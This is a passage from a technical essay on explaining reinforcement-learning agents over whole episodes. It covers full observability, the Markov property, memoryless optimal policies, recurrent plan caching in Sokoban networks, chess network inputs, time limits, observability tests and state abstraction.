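# Full observability and a compact Markov state as conditions for explaining an agent from input to action over a whole episode

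## Agents, states and what it takes to explain an episode

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward to act in a world such as a board game, a simulated building or a web browser. Researchers call the program the agent and everything outside it the environment. In most current systems the agent is a neural network, and its decision rule is whatever the network's weights compute. Training sets those weights, which may number in the millions or billions, so nobody writes the rule by hand.

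The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. For a network that produces one output and stops, such as an image classifier, this means explaining that output. But an agent acts dozens or hundreds of times in a row. Each action changes what it encounters next, and a mistake at move 5 may cause problems at move 60. Explaining an agent therefore means explaining the whole run from the first observation to the last action, called an episode. The difficulty depends on both the network and the world, particularly on how much of the world the agent observes at each step.

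### The loop between agent and world

Time runs in steps. At step t:

1. The world is in a state sₜ, a full description of how things stand at that moment.
2. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which may contain all of the state or only part of it.
3. The agent updates its recurrent state, the activations it carries from one step to the next: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ).
4. The agent picks an action aₜ on the basis of hₜ.
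5. The world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the loop begins again.

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it runs, as opposed to the weights, which stay constant after training. The function f is the network itself, so it is the same at every step, and only the observation and the recurrent state change.

Some agents have no recurrent state. A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer from the current input alone and keeps nothing for the next step. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, so its output can depend on earlier inputs.

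Writing the update out for three steps gives h₃ = f(f(f(h₀, o₁), o₂), o₃), where h₀ is a constant starting value, usually all zeros. The recurrent state can therefore hold only what the weights have made of the observations so far. (Some networks also take their own previous action as an input, which adds one more term at each step.)

### Markov decision processes, seen and half-seen

The standard mathematical model of a world that an agent acts in is the Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four things:

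- S, a set of states;
- A, a set of actions;
- T, a transition function, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
- R, a reward function, where R(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s.

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. A rule for choosing actions is a policy.

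T relies on the Markov property, the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on what may count as a state, which has to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. The position of a ball in flight is not enough, since it leaves open which way the ball is going. Adding the ball's velocity meets the requirement, at least if there is no wind.

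In a Markov decision process, the agent always knows which state it is in. The partially observable version drops that assumption and adds a set of possible observations, Ω, and an observation function, O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building, which may be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor but cannot tell which from where it stands. Aliasing occurs when different states produce the same observation. A robot that relies only on its latest observation has to act the same way in every place that looks the same, which is unlikely to work well. It needs a memory of what it has seen and done, which the paper provides with a belief, a running probability distribution over states.

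Full observability means that each observation on its own identifies the state. An observation can do this without listing facts about the state. For example, a picture of a board is enough if no two different boards give the same picture.

### Sokoban

Most of the detailed work on explaining agents over many steps uses Sokoban, a puzzle Hiroyuki Imabayashi created in 1981. The name is Japanese for "warehouse keeper". The player stands in a small warehouse of walls and floor squares and has to get a box onto every floor square marked as a target. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if the square beyond contains neither a wall nor another box, but the player cannot pull boxes.

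The game is hard, even though the player can see the whole board, because boxes can't be pulled. A box in a corner stays there for good, and unless that corner is a target the level is lost, though the player can keep walking around indefinitely. A box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but never come away from it. With boards of any size, the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

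*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of the game that researchers commonly use. It has four boxes, four targets and a 10 by 10 grid with walls around the edge, which leaves 8 by 8 squares to play in. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking a box off, and gains 10 for finishing. The paper's network receives the board as an image with one pixel per square, and each pixel's colour indicates what is on that square.

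Sokoban is a very clean example of a Markov decision process. For a given map of walls and targets, the state is the position of the agent and of the four boxes. There are four actions. Every value of T is 0 or 1, because no action has a random outcome. Where the boxes can go next doesn't depend on how they reached their current positions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) describe Sokoban as episodic, fully observable and deterministic in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

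If the agent received only the nine squares around itself, it would no longer observe the full state. The rules and the state would stay the same, but the boxes elsewhere would become unobserved variables, and an agent that forgot where it had left them would struggle.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a named quantity from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues used probes to test whether a Sokoban network represents its own future pushes. They labeled each square of the board with the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never". Their smallest probe scores each of the five labels with a learned weighted sum of the 32 activations that one layer holds for the square. It has 160 parameters, too few to do much computation itself. Similar probes trained on the raw board did far worse, so the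 network had evidently computed something about its future that is hard to read directly from the board.

Networks encode some information they don't use, so a probe can recover a property that plays no part in the network's output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this on synthetic language tasks. Probes recovered a linguistic property from the network's activations well above chance, even when the experimenters had distributed that property as random noise.

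To show that an agent uses information in its activations, researchers need to intervene, which means deliberately changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Ablation, the bluntest intervention, sets some activations to zero (or, in a common variant, to their average) to find out what the agent can no longer do. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise intervention in their 2024 paper. If p is the list of weights a probe has learned for "up", and h is the activations it reads, the probe's score for "up" is p · h. They made the smallest change to h that raised this score to a chosen level, pushed the scores for the other directions to zero, and recorded how often the agent's action changed to match.

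| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1, out of 100) | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction the agent will move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box is more accurate than the probe for the agent's direction, yet changing the information it reads has almost no effect on the agent's behavior. The network may encode this information without using it, or the intervention may have missed the activations through which the information affects behavior. There is some evidence of such a miss for the agent's direction. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the same network and edited individual activations chosen by inspection. Counting a success whenever any alternative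 direction could be induced, they redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the old probe. They concluded that the probe had put part of its weight on activations that only correlate with the ones that affect the agent's direction. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that the network uses some information, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

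### The closure test

An end-to-end explanation is an account that runs from observation through internal mechanism to action and holds at every step of an episode. There is a fairly simple way to check a candidate. Take each quantity that appears in the explanation of step t and ask where it comes from. Only three answers are acceptable:

- the current observation oₜ;
- the weights;
- a stored quantity in hₜ₋₁ that already has an explanation.

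If every quantity has one of these sources, the explanation is closed. Most of the difficulty is in showing that a stored quantity has already been explained, because its explanation has to pass the same test at step t−1, and so on back to the constant h₀. As in a proof by induction, an account of the starting value and an account of one update together cover an episode of any length.

The test excludes some explanations that sound reasonable. "The agent turned left because the key is behind the left door" fails if the door is shut, because the key's position is then unobserved and a network cannot act on information that never reached it. It can act on a stored trace of having seen the key earlier, or on a learned tendency, stored in its weights, to try left doors. An explanation that relies on the trace must also include which observation created it and what has preserved it since.

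An explanation that passes the test must also use few quantities, and a person must be able to name them. A printout of every multiplication the network performs would be closed by construction, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the network. A closed explanation can also be false, so each link needs support from interventions.

Here is the test applied to a single move. The agent stands just to the left of a box, a target lies further to the right, and the agent moves right. "It is pushing the box to the target" describes this from outside. The 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues gives an account from inside. The network keeps its activations in channels, each of which is a grid with one number per square of the board. Working backwards from the action:

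1. The output layers pick "right" because a channel that stands for "next action: right" is active. It gets its value from other activations at the same step.
2. That channel is active because other channels mark a rightward move at the agent's own square. The current observation supplies the agent's location.
3. The marks for the agent's path copy the marks for the box's path, shifted to the square where the agent has to stand in order to push. The weights supply the shift.
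4. The marks for the box's path were, for the most part, in the recurrent state before the current board arrived.

The last item is a cached plan, future moves that the network has stored to avoid recomputing them. To complete the explanation, the paper has to explain how the plan got there. When the level begins, the weights convert the observed boxes and targets into short path marks beside them. Further weights extend the marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they reach walls. After each move, the new observation shows the agent and the box in new places, which cancels the mark for the move just made. The plan at step t is thus the plan at step t−1, minus the executed move, plus any extension or correction the weights have added, and it can be traced back through these updates to the first board.

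The explanation of this move is mostly complete, but the support for its links is uneven. Overwriting the next-action channels changed the agent's move as intended in about 99% of trials, and overwriting the path marks did so in 88%. But 21 of the network's 96 channels are unlabelled because nobody could work out what they represent. When the researchers erased what the 37 channels outside the path group carry over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 10.5%. Those 37 include all the unlabelled channels and some whose function is known, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the unlabelled ones.

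It is odd that the network stores a plan, because Sokoban doesn't require one. The board shows the whole state at every step, and a fully observed Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. If a feedforward network had made the same move, the observation and the weights would be enough to explain it. An explanation of this network's moves must also cover the stored plan, which raises the question of how much seeing the entire board reduces what has to be explained.

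## When the current observation is enough

A network that sees the whole board doesn't have to remember things that have dropped out of view. Whether it has to remember anything else has a fairly clear mathematical answer, which depends on exactly what the observation contains.

### Full observability and the Markov property

Full observability means that each observation o that can occur has a nonzero probability O(s, a, o) in only one state s, whatever action a came before. The current observation therefore determines the state at every step, so sₜ = g(oₜ) for some function g.

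Several observations may belong to the same state. If a Sokoban program picked a random colour scheme for every frame, the same board could appear in many different pictures, but you could still identify the board from any one of them. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of world, where each state has its own separate set of observations, a "block MDP".

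The Markov property is a condition on prediction. Let xₜ be any summary of the situation at step t, such as the state, the observation, or the observation together with the agent's memory. The summary is Markov if

Pr(xₜ₊₁, rₜ | xₜ, aₜ) = Pr(xₜ₊₁, rₜ | xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, x₁, a₁),

where rₜ is the reward at step t. In other words, the next summary and the reward are conditionally independent of everything earlier, given the present summary and action. Someone who knows xₜ and aₜ gains nothing by also looking up the past.

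Full observability makes the observations Markov, meaning that once the current observation and action are known, the past doesn't change the probabilities of the reward or the next observation. This is because the current observation determines the state, the state and the action determine the probabilities of the reward and the next state, and the next state determines the probabilities of the next observation.

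An observation can be Markov without revealing the full state. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, illustrate this with Battleship, a game in which a player fires at squares of a grid to sink hidden ships. If the observation is a grid of every past hit and miss, it is Markov, because earlier grids contain nothing that the latest one lacks. But many arrangements of ships fit the same grid, so it does not identify the state, and remembering earlier grids would not help the agent narrow them down. (An observation that gave only the result of the last shot would be neither Markov nor complete.) Whether memory can help therefore depends on whether the observation is Markov, and full observability is a simple way to guarantee that it is.

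### The memoryless-policy theorem

Suppose the world has finitely many states and actions, and the agent wants the largest expected return. The return is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A standard theorem, which Allen and colleagues take from Puterman's 1994 textbook, guarantees that some optimal policy is deterministic and memoryless, meaning that it is a fixed table with one action per state. No other policy has a higher expected return, even if it uses the full history or chooses actions at random.

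The proof uses the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The equation has exactly one solution, because putting two different guesses into the right-hand side brings them closer together, by a factor of γ or better. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

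1. No policy does better than V. Take any policy, with any amount of memory, and let M be the largest amount by which its expected return, after any history, exceeds the value of the current state. One step later it can again exceed V by at most M, but the discount shrinks that to γM. So M ≤ γM, which is only possible if M is zero or negative.
2. A memoryless policy achieves V. In each state, pick an action that attains the maximum, and always the same one if several tie. The expected return of this policy satisfies the Bellman equation with the chosen action in place of the maximum. V satisfies that equation too, and it has only one solution, so the two are equal.

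The equation does not include the history, so two histories that end in the same state leave the agent with the same options and prospects.

Under full observability, the agent can read the state off the observation, so the table becomes a rule from observations to actions. A network therefore needs to store nothing from one step to the next, but the theorem sets no upper limit on how much it does store. A network that stores a plan and follows it can earn exactly as much reward in training as one that works out every move afresh.

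The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to find the action. A full table for Sokoban would need an entry for every arrangement of every level. A network has to approximate that table with a limited number of layers, and reusing results stored from earlier steps might save some computation.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) reports results for several networks trained on Sokoban for a billion steps and tested on new levels. A plain convolutional network, which keeps nothing between steps, solved 92% of the levels, and a large feedforward ResNet solved 96%. A recurrent network of the design that Bush and colleagues later probed solved 99%, but another recurrent network, without the grid-shaped layers that suit a board, solved only 74%. So a network can play Sokoban well without memory, and having memory does not guarantee that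 it will. The designs differ in several respects, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 96% and 99% comes from memory.

### Two rooms that look the same

The guarantee no longer holds once states share observations. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, prove this with a world that has two states, two actions and a single observation. The states are like two identical-looking rooms, a and b. Action A always ends with the agent in room a, and action B always ends with it in room b. The agent gains R whenever it changes rooms and loses R whenever it stays.

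An agent that could see the room number would change rooms at every step and gain R each time. A deterministic memoryless policy has only one observation to react to, so it must pick the same action at every step. If that action is A, the agent gains R at most once, when it enters room a, and loses R at every step after that.

The agent does better by tossing a coin. If it picks A with probability p, then from the second step on it is in room a with probability p, and its expected reward per step is −R(2p − 1)². This reaches its maximum of zero when p is ½. So the best memoryless policy here has to randomise, which is never necessary in a fully observed Markov decision process.

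The agent does far better still if it remembers one bit, its own last action, and picks the other action next. It then alternates A, B, A, B and so on regardless of its observations, which makes this an open-loop policy. It makes at most one mistake, on the first step.

| Policy | Stored between steps | Return with R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| See the room number and change rooms | nothing | 10 |
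| Alternate A and B without seeing it | one bit | 8 or 10, depending on the starting room |
| Toss a fair coin | nothing | 0 on average |
| Always A | nothing | −10 or −8, depending on the starting room |

Even when it starts in the better room, the policy "always A" falls short of the best possible return by 2γR/(1 − γ), which is 18 here and grows without limit as R grows. Singh and colleagues conclude that learning methods designed for fully observed worlds do not necessarily degrade gracefully, since confusing just two states can be enough to make them fail.

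Explanations also get longer when an agent relies on memory. If the agent observes its room number, the observation and the weights are enough to explain any move, as in "it is in room a, so it goes to room b." The alternating agent's moves depend on a stored bit, so a complete explanation has to include how the previous step wrote that bit.

Real tasks are often easier than this one. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) notes that memoryless policies can do fairly well in many partially observable domains. However, it also cites a proof by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. If an agent keeps a complete belief over states, the original theorem applies again because the belief is Markov, but the agent then has to store that belief.

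### Velocity

Some observations look complete but omit part of the state. A single frame of a video game, for example, doesn't show the velocity of a moving ball. The usual remedy in Atari games is to give the network the last four frames, so that it can get the velocity from the change in position between frames. Researchers generally assume that four frames are enough.

How far back an agent has to look depends on what is missing from its current observation. Tao and colleagues discuss simulated walking robots with either the velocities or the positions removed from their observations. An agent without velocities can recover them from a few recent positions, but an agent without positions has to add up its velocities over the whole episode, so a short stack of frames is not enough.

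Designers can also draw the missing quantity into the image. CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin while dodging buzzsaws and moving enemies, paints velocity information into the top left corner of each frame. The network analysed in *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton and colleagues, 2020) could therefore read its own speed from a single frame. The paper used the original version of the game, but the later version in the Procgen benchmark has no such patch, so results about how the network handles velocity may not carry over.

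The patch doesn't make CoinRun fully observable. For example, enemies patrol left and right, and a still image shows which way an enemy is heading only if its appearance indicates the direction, perhaps through the white trail behind it.

### Chess positions

A chess diagram shows where every piece stands, which seems like everything. But some of the rules depend on what happened earlier:

- Castling, a joint move of king and rook, is legal only if neither piece has moved before.
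- A pawn may capture an enemy pawn "en passant" only if that pawn has just advanced two squares to land beside it.
- A player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, or after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

Two identical diagrams can therefore be different states. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, gives an idea of how much extra input it takes to tell them apart. Its network is feedforward, so anything it uses from earlier in the game has to arrive in the observation. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, list its inputs, which consist of 112 grids of 8 by 8 numbers:

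| Grids | Content |
|---|---|
| 12 | the pieces, by type and colour |
| 1 | whether the position is a repetition |
| 91 | the seven previous boards, encoded like the current one |
| 4 | castling rights |
| 1 | the side to move |
| 1 | half-moves since the last capture or pawn move |
| 2 | constants with no function |

None of these grids encodes en passant, but the previous board shows where the enemy pawn came from. The list is still not quite a full state. A position can recur after dozens of moves, but the input goes back only seven half-moves, so the network cannot always detect that a move would repeat an older position.

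Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the history of past positions from the network's input. Their main method was to run the network on a slightly altered board and copy some of the resulting activations into a run on the real one, which is awkward if every altered board also needs an invented history. They first tried blank, repeated or made-up histories. In most cases this barely affected the network's output, but on some boards it changed the output a lot, for reasons they could not identify. So they trained the network further until it behaved the same with or without a history, and then supplied none.

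The modified network kept its castling inputs and was as strong as the original, both on Jenner and colleagues' puzzles and in games between the two networks. This suggests that a strong player needs little from the past boards. The researchers suspect that these boards mostly save computation, since the opponent's last move is a clue to what the opponent is threatening. Judging by the list of inputs, the modified network cannot see whether an en passant capture is available, but it can't play an illegal one because the program removes illegal moves at the end.

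In later work, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the modified network, while Sandmann and colleagues used the original for most of their experiments. To obtain a genuine history for each puzzle, they downloaded the real game it came from on the website Lichess and replayed it up to the puzzle. They mention minor differences between the two versions on individual positions. An explanation of the original network is longer because it has to allow for seven extra boards, but these all arrive with the current observation, and there is no recurrent state to account for.

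### Time limits

Sokoban training episodes commonly stop after 120 steps, but the board doesn't show how many steps remain. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that if the task is to do well within the limit, the remaining time is part of the state. If an agent can't see it, situations that differ only in the time left look identical, a problem called aliasing.

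Their simplest example is a world where the agent starts in a safe place and can stay there for nothing or jump. The jump pays 1 but lands the agent in a trap that costs 1 at every later step. With a clock, the best plan is to wait and jump on the very last step. Without memory or a clock, the agent cannot find that moment, and the best it can do is never jump. (This holds for episodes of three steps or more. With exactly two steps, an agent that tosses a coin each time earns ¼ on average, which is another case where randomising helps.)

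In Sokoban, the clock should matter only near the end of an episode that has gone badly. Leaving discounting aside, there are two cases:

- If the shortest solution fits into the remaining steps, the agent should follow it, whether it has 30 steps left or 100.
- If no solution fits, the 10 points for finishing the level are out of reach. The agent should push a nearby box onto any target it can reach in time, even if the box belongs elsewhere and the push makes the level unsolvable.

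With plenty of time left, the same push would lose the 10 points. The best move on a board can therefore depend on the time left, so the board alone is not strictly a full observation. A network that solves nearly every level in time will rarely reach such a board.

An unseen clock can also disturb training when the best policy doesn't depend on it. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with two goals that give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move reduces the reward by 1, standing still has no penalty, and episodes last three steps. The best policy is to walk to a goal if one is close enough and otherwise to stand still, which requires no clock. But a standard learner without a clock learned to walk towards the nearest goal from everywhere, including squares too far away to reach it in time. It had averaged experiences with different amounts of time left, so the high values of squares near the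 goals raised its estimates for squares out of reach. Across 19 simulated control tasks, adding the remaining time to the input improved the performance and stability of a widely used learning algorithm. With this input, a hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended.

When a time limit exists only to keep training varied, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the learner treat the cut-off as an interruption and add in the estimated value of what would have come next. The state then no longer needs to include the clock. A hopping robot trained this way on 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps.

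*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions drone missions that end when the battery runs down, so the battery charge acts as a clock, and an observation without it would not be Markov. A recurrent network can also track the time left by counting steps, if the step limit is fixed. The recurrent state of a Sokoban network may therefore include a step counter, since the time left is useful and the board doesn't show it.

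### Testing for the Markov property from data

For a board game, someone can read the rules and list what the observation leaves out. In a less familiar environment, they have to infer this from data. The direct test is whether earlier observations improve predictions of the next observation and reward, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

Allen and colleagues found a less demanding test, which compares two ways of estimating an observation's value, the expected return from that point on under a fixed memoryless policy.

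- The Monte Carlo estimate is the average of the returns that actually followed the observation.
- The one-step estimate is the average of the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next observation. It relies on the next observation containing everything relevant to the future.

A parameter λ interpolates between the one-step estimate (λ = 0) and the Monte Carlo estimate (λ = 1). The λ-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the estimates for two values of λ, over all observation-action pairs. Singh and colleagues pointed out in 1994 that one-step estimates go wrong under aliasing, and the newer paper uses that error to detect aliasing.

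In the T-maze, a standard test of memory, the agent starts on a blue or a red square with equal probability. It walks along a corridor whose squares all look the same and comes to a junction. The reward is up if the starting square was blue and down if it was red. Suppose the correct exit gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives 0, there is no discounting, and the agent's policy is to go up two times out of three.

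Monte Carlo correctly gives blue a value of ⅔ and red a value of ⅓. The one-step method works backwards from the junction, which looks the same in both cases and is worth ½ on average. It therefore assigns ½ to the corridor squares and to both blue and red, an error of ⅙ for each colour.

Allen and colleagues proved that the λ-discrepancy is zero for every policy if the world is fully observable, and that if at least one policy gives a discrepancy above zero, almost every policy does. In the T-maze, the discrepancy is zero for a policy that goes up exactly half the time, because blue and red are then both worth ½, but the slightest change to the policy raises it above zero. In their own T-maze experiment, they blended perfect observations with aliased ones, and the discrepancy rose from zero as the aliasing increased.

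The test can miss a need for memory. In Parity Check, the agent sees one colour, then another, and must go up if both belong to the same family (red and pink, or blue and cyan) and down otherwise. Neither colour alone predicts the reward, so every observation has an expected return of zero and the discrepancy is zero for every policy, even though the task is impossible without memory. Adding one bit of memory with a randomly chosen update rule fixes this, because almost any such rule produces a discrepancy here but would make no difference in a fully observed world.

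The theorems concern exact values, so estimates from a half-trained model can differ for reasons unrelated to observability. The theorems also assume a memoryless policy. A recurrent agent may act differently on the same board depending on what it has stored, so the two estimates can disagree even if the board shows everything. To test the environment separately from the agent, researchers need data from a memoryless policy.

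The discrepancy is also useful in training. Allen and colleagues gave a recurrent agent two value estimates and penalised it for any difference between them, which pushed it to remember whatever made them differ. Agents trained this way did better than ordinary recurrent agents on all four of the hard tasks they tried, including Battleship and a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors. In the largest version of RockSample, where a rover has to find the good rocks with a noisy sensor, the ordinary agents learned to leave at once for a guaranteed 10 points and never found a better strategy.

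Another approach is to measure how much worse agents perform without the missing information. Tao and colleagues call a task memory-improvable if agents with more state information outperform agents with less, other things being equal. They assembled a suite of such tasks, POBAX, and trained each kind of agent 30 times per task. In every task, agents with extra information outperformed memoryless agents that had only the observations. Three kinds of agent with memory performed somewhere in between, as expected if memory made up for part of what the observations lacked.

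Scores are an indirect measure, though. On several simulated-robot tasks outside the suite, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with incomplete observations outperformed memoryless agents with complete ones, so the recurrent networks must have had some advantage besides making up for missing information. Settings such as network width and the number of copies of the world running in parallel also affected the results a good deal.

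An agent's reward also depends on the type of memory it uses. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) replaces the recurrent part of the POBAX agents with one that preserves the overall size of its stored signal, and reports up to two or three times the baseline reward on tasks such as RockSample. Part of the earlier shortfall therefore evidently came from the networks rather than the tasks.

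A gap in scores also depends on whether the missing information affects reward, and observations can be non-Markov even when it doesn't. For example, the Sokoban board never shows the clock, but adding it would hardly change the score of a network that nearly always finishes in time.

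## How a small, complete state lets one explanation cover every step

A state has to be small as well as Markov before one explanation can cover many steps. The full history of an episode is always Markov. If xₜ contains everything the agent has observed and done up to step t, it already contains xₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₂ and so on, so they add no information. But the history gets longer at each step, so no two steps of an episode share the same one, and an explanation based on histories would need a new case for every move.

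In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) treats reducing raw histories to a small set of Markov states as a separate problem, and calls it an art that takes designers a lot of effort. The inventor of a board game has already done most of this work, because the rules are written in terms of pieces and squares and mostly don't depend on how the pieces got there.

### What "compact" means

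People may call a state compact because it takes few bits to write down, because it has few possible values, or because it divides into parts that a person can name. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible values, so a state that is short to write down can still have far too many values to list.

Sokoban is a good example. Take an open interior of 8 by 8 squares with fixed targets. There are C(64, 4) = 635,376 ways to place four identical boxes, and the agent can stand on any of the other 60 squares, which gives 635,376 × 60 = 38,122,560 arrangements. Telling them apart takes about 25 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store four letters of text. (Inner walls reduce the count.)

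The number of possible histories grows much faster. With four actions per step, 30 moves allow 4³⁰ action sequences, about 10¹⁸, which take 60 bits to tell apart. That is about 30 billion sequences for every arrangement, so many sequences must end on the same board. After 120 moves, a common time limit, identifying the sequence takes 240 bits, while the board still takes 25.

A table of what each action does on each of the 38 million boards would have about 152 million entries, too many for anyone to read. A few sentences of rules can replace it because the rules are local. A move changes the position of the agent and at most one box, and its outcome depends only on the next two squares in that direction. Bush and colleagues relied on this locality when they chose what to probe for. Since the future of a square depends on the squares around it, they expected the network to represent facts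 about individual squares rather than whole boards.

A state with few bits does not guarantee such simple rules. Suppose somebody numbers the 38 million arrangements in random order and shows the agent only the current arrangement's number. That number takes the same 25 bits, identifies the state and is Markov. But pushing a box to the right might change it from 7,204,551 to 31,880,016, and no part of either number stands for a box.

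| Description of a Sokoban position | Bits | Possible values | Parts a person can name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 moves that led to it from a known start | 60 | about 10¹⁸ | 30 moves, and one more at each step |
| Squares of the boxes and the agent | about 25 | 38,122,560 | five positions |
| Random serial number | about 25 | 38,122,560 | none |

For explaining an agent, a state is compact if it is short to write down and splits into a few parts that a person can name, even if it has many possible values.

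An observation can contain much more data than the state it identifies. The agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) walk through 8 by 8 mazes, which they see as colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 colour values. Within one maze, only the agent's position changes, and 6 bits are enough to specify it because there are at most 64 squares. Once researchers have shown how a network computes the agent's position from the pixels, the rest of the explanation can refer to positions.

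### When two states can count as one

Some states differ only in details that don't matter. A state abstraction is a map that sends several detailed states to a single simpler one, and bisimulation is an exact criterion for doing this without loss. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, a grouping of states into classes is a bisimulation if any two states s and s′ in the same class satisfy two conditions for every action a:

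- The immediate reward is the same: R(s, a) = R(s′, a).
- For every class C, the probability of landing somewhere in C is the same: Σ T(s, a, u) = Σ T(s′, a, u), where the sums run over the states u in C.

The definition of the classes refers to the classes themselves, so you have to check a grouping as a whole. One way to find the coarsest grouping that works is to group all states with the same rewards, then keep splitting any class whose members lead to different classes until none remain. The idea builds on lumpability, a 1960 criterion for grouping the states of a random process so that the groups also form a Markov process.

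*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes. The task depends on where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but not on the wallpaper, so a bisimulation can merge rooms that differ only in wallpaper.

The Sokoban count already includes a merge of this kind. If each box had a name, there would be 24 times as many states, or 914,941,440. Swapping the names affects neither the rewards nor where anything can move, so the 24 versions of each board belong in one class. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) develops a more general framework based on homomorphisms, which map one decision process to another while preserving its structure. A homomorphism can also rename actions, so if the walls and targets are symmetric, it can merge a board with its mirror image by swapping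 "left" and "right". Bisimulation generally can't, because it compares states under the same action.

The reward affects which states merge. Suppose Sokoban gave points only for finishing a level and kept its usual penalty of 0.1 per step. All boards on which the level is already lost would then be bisimilar, since every action would give a reward of −0.1 and lead to another lost board. Under the standard rewards they are not all bisimilar, because the agent can still gain or lose a point by moving boxes on and off targets.

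Having few states isn't enough on its own. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns about methods that train a network to produce an abstract state while also training a model to predict the next one. The network can map every observation to zero, which makes the next state perfectly predictable but the abstraction useless. The reward condition rules this out if rewards vary, but is much less effective when they are rare.

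Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact merging also helps little when no two situations are exactly alike. They instead study approximate merging, which treats similar states as equal and accepts some error.

Explaining a particular agent may require a different grouping from solving the task. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) fixes a policy and merges state-action pairs that have the same return distribution under it. This grouping is never finer than bisimulation and usually much coarser, but it is too coarse for explaining actions. For example, one board may need a single upward push to finish, and another a single push to the right. Both pushes give the same return, so the two state-action pairs merge, and the merged description no longer includes the direction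 of the push.

In other cases bisimulation is the coarser of the two, because a trained network may react to details that don't affect the task. If a robot turns left whenever the wallpaper is green, an explanation of its behavior has to include the wallpaper. Bisimulation shows which details an ideal agent can ignore, but finding out which ones a trained network ignores requires experiments on that network.

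### From one step to a whole episode

The argument that a complete state makes an episode explainable has three premises:

1. The observation is the state, so each board gives one picture and no two boards share a picture.
2. The action depends only on the current observation, or on stored quantities that someone could recompute from it.
3. The person giving the explanation knows the world's transition rule.

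If all of these conditions hold, a correct explanation of one step, applied repeatedly, explains the whole episode. In a deterministic world, let F(s) be the board that follows when the network acts on board s. The explanation of one step gives the network's action on s, and the transition rule gives the resulting board, so together they give F. If the first board is s₁, the second is F(s₁), the third is F(F(s₁)), and an episode of 120 steps applies F 120 times. If actions or outcomes are partly random, the same procedure gives a probability for each possible episode.

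The second premise allows the network to store a quantity m, as long as m always equals k(o), where o is the current observation and k is a fixed function. The explanation then only has to add that each update keeps m equal to k(o). It can leave out when the network first stored m and what has happened since. The memoryless-policy theorem guarantees that some optimal policy satisfies this premise, but a trained network may not. For example, a network that caches plans violates the premise if two routes to the same board leave it with different plans and it then acts differently.

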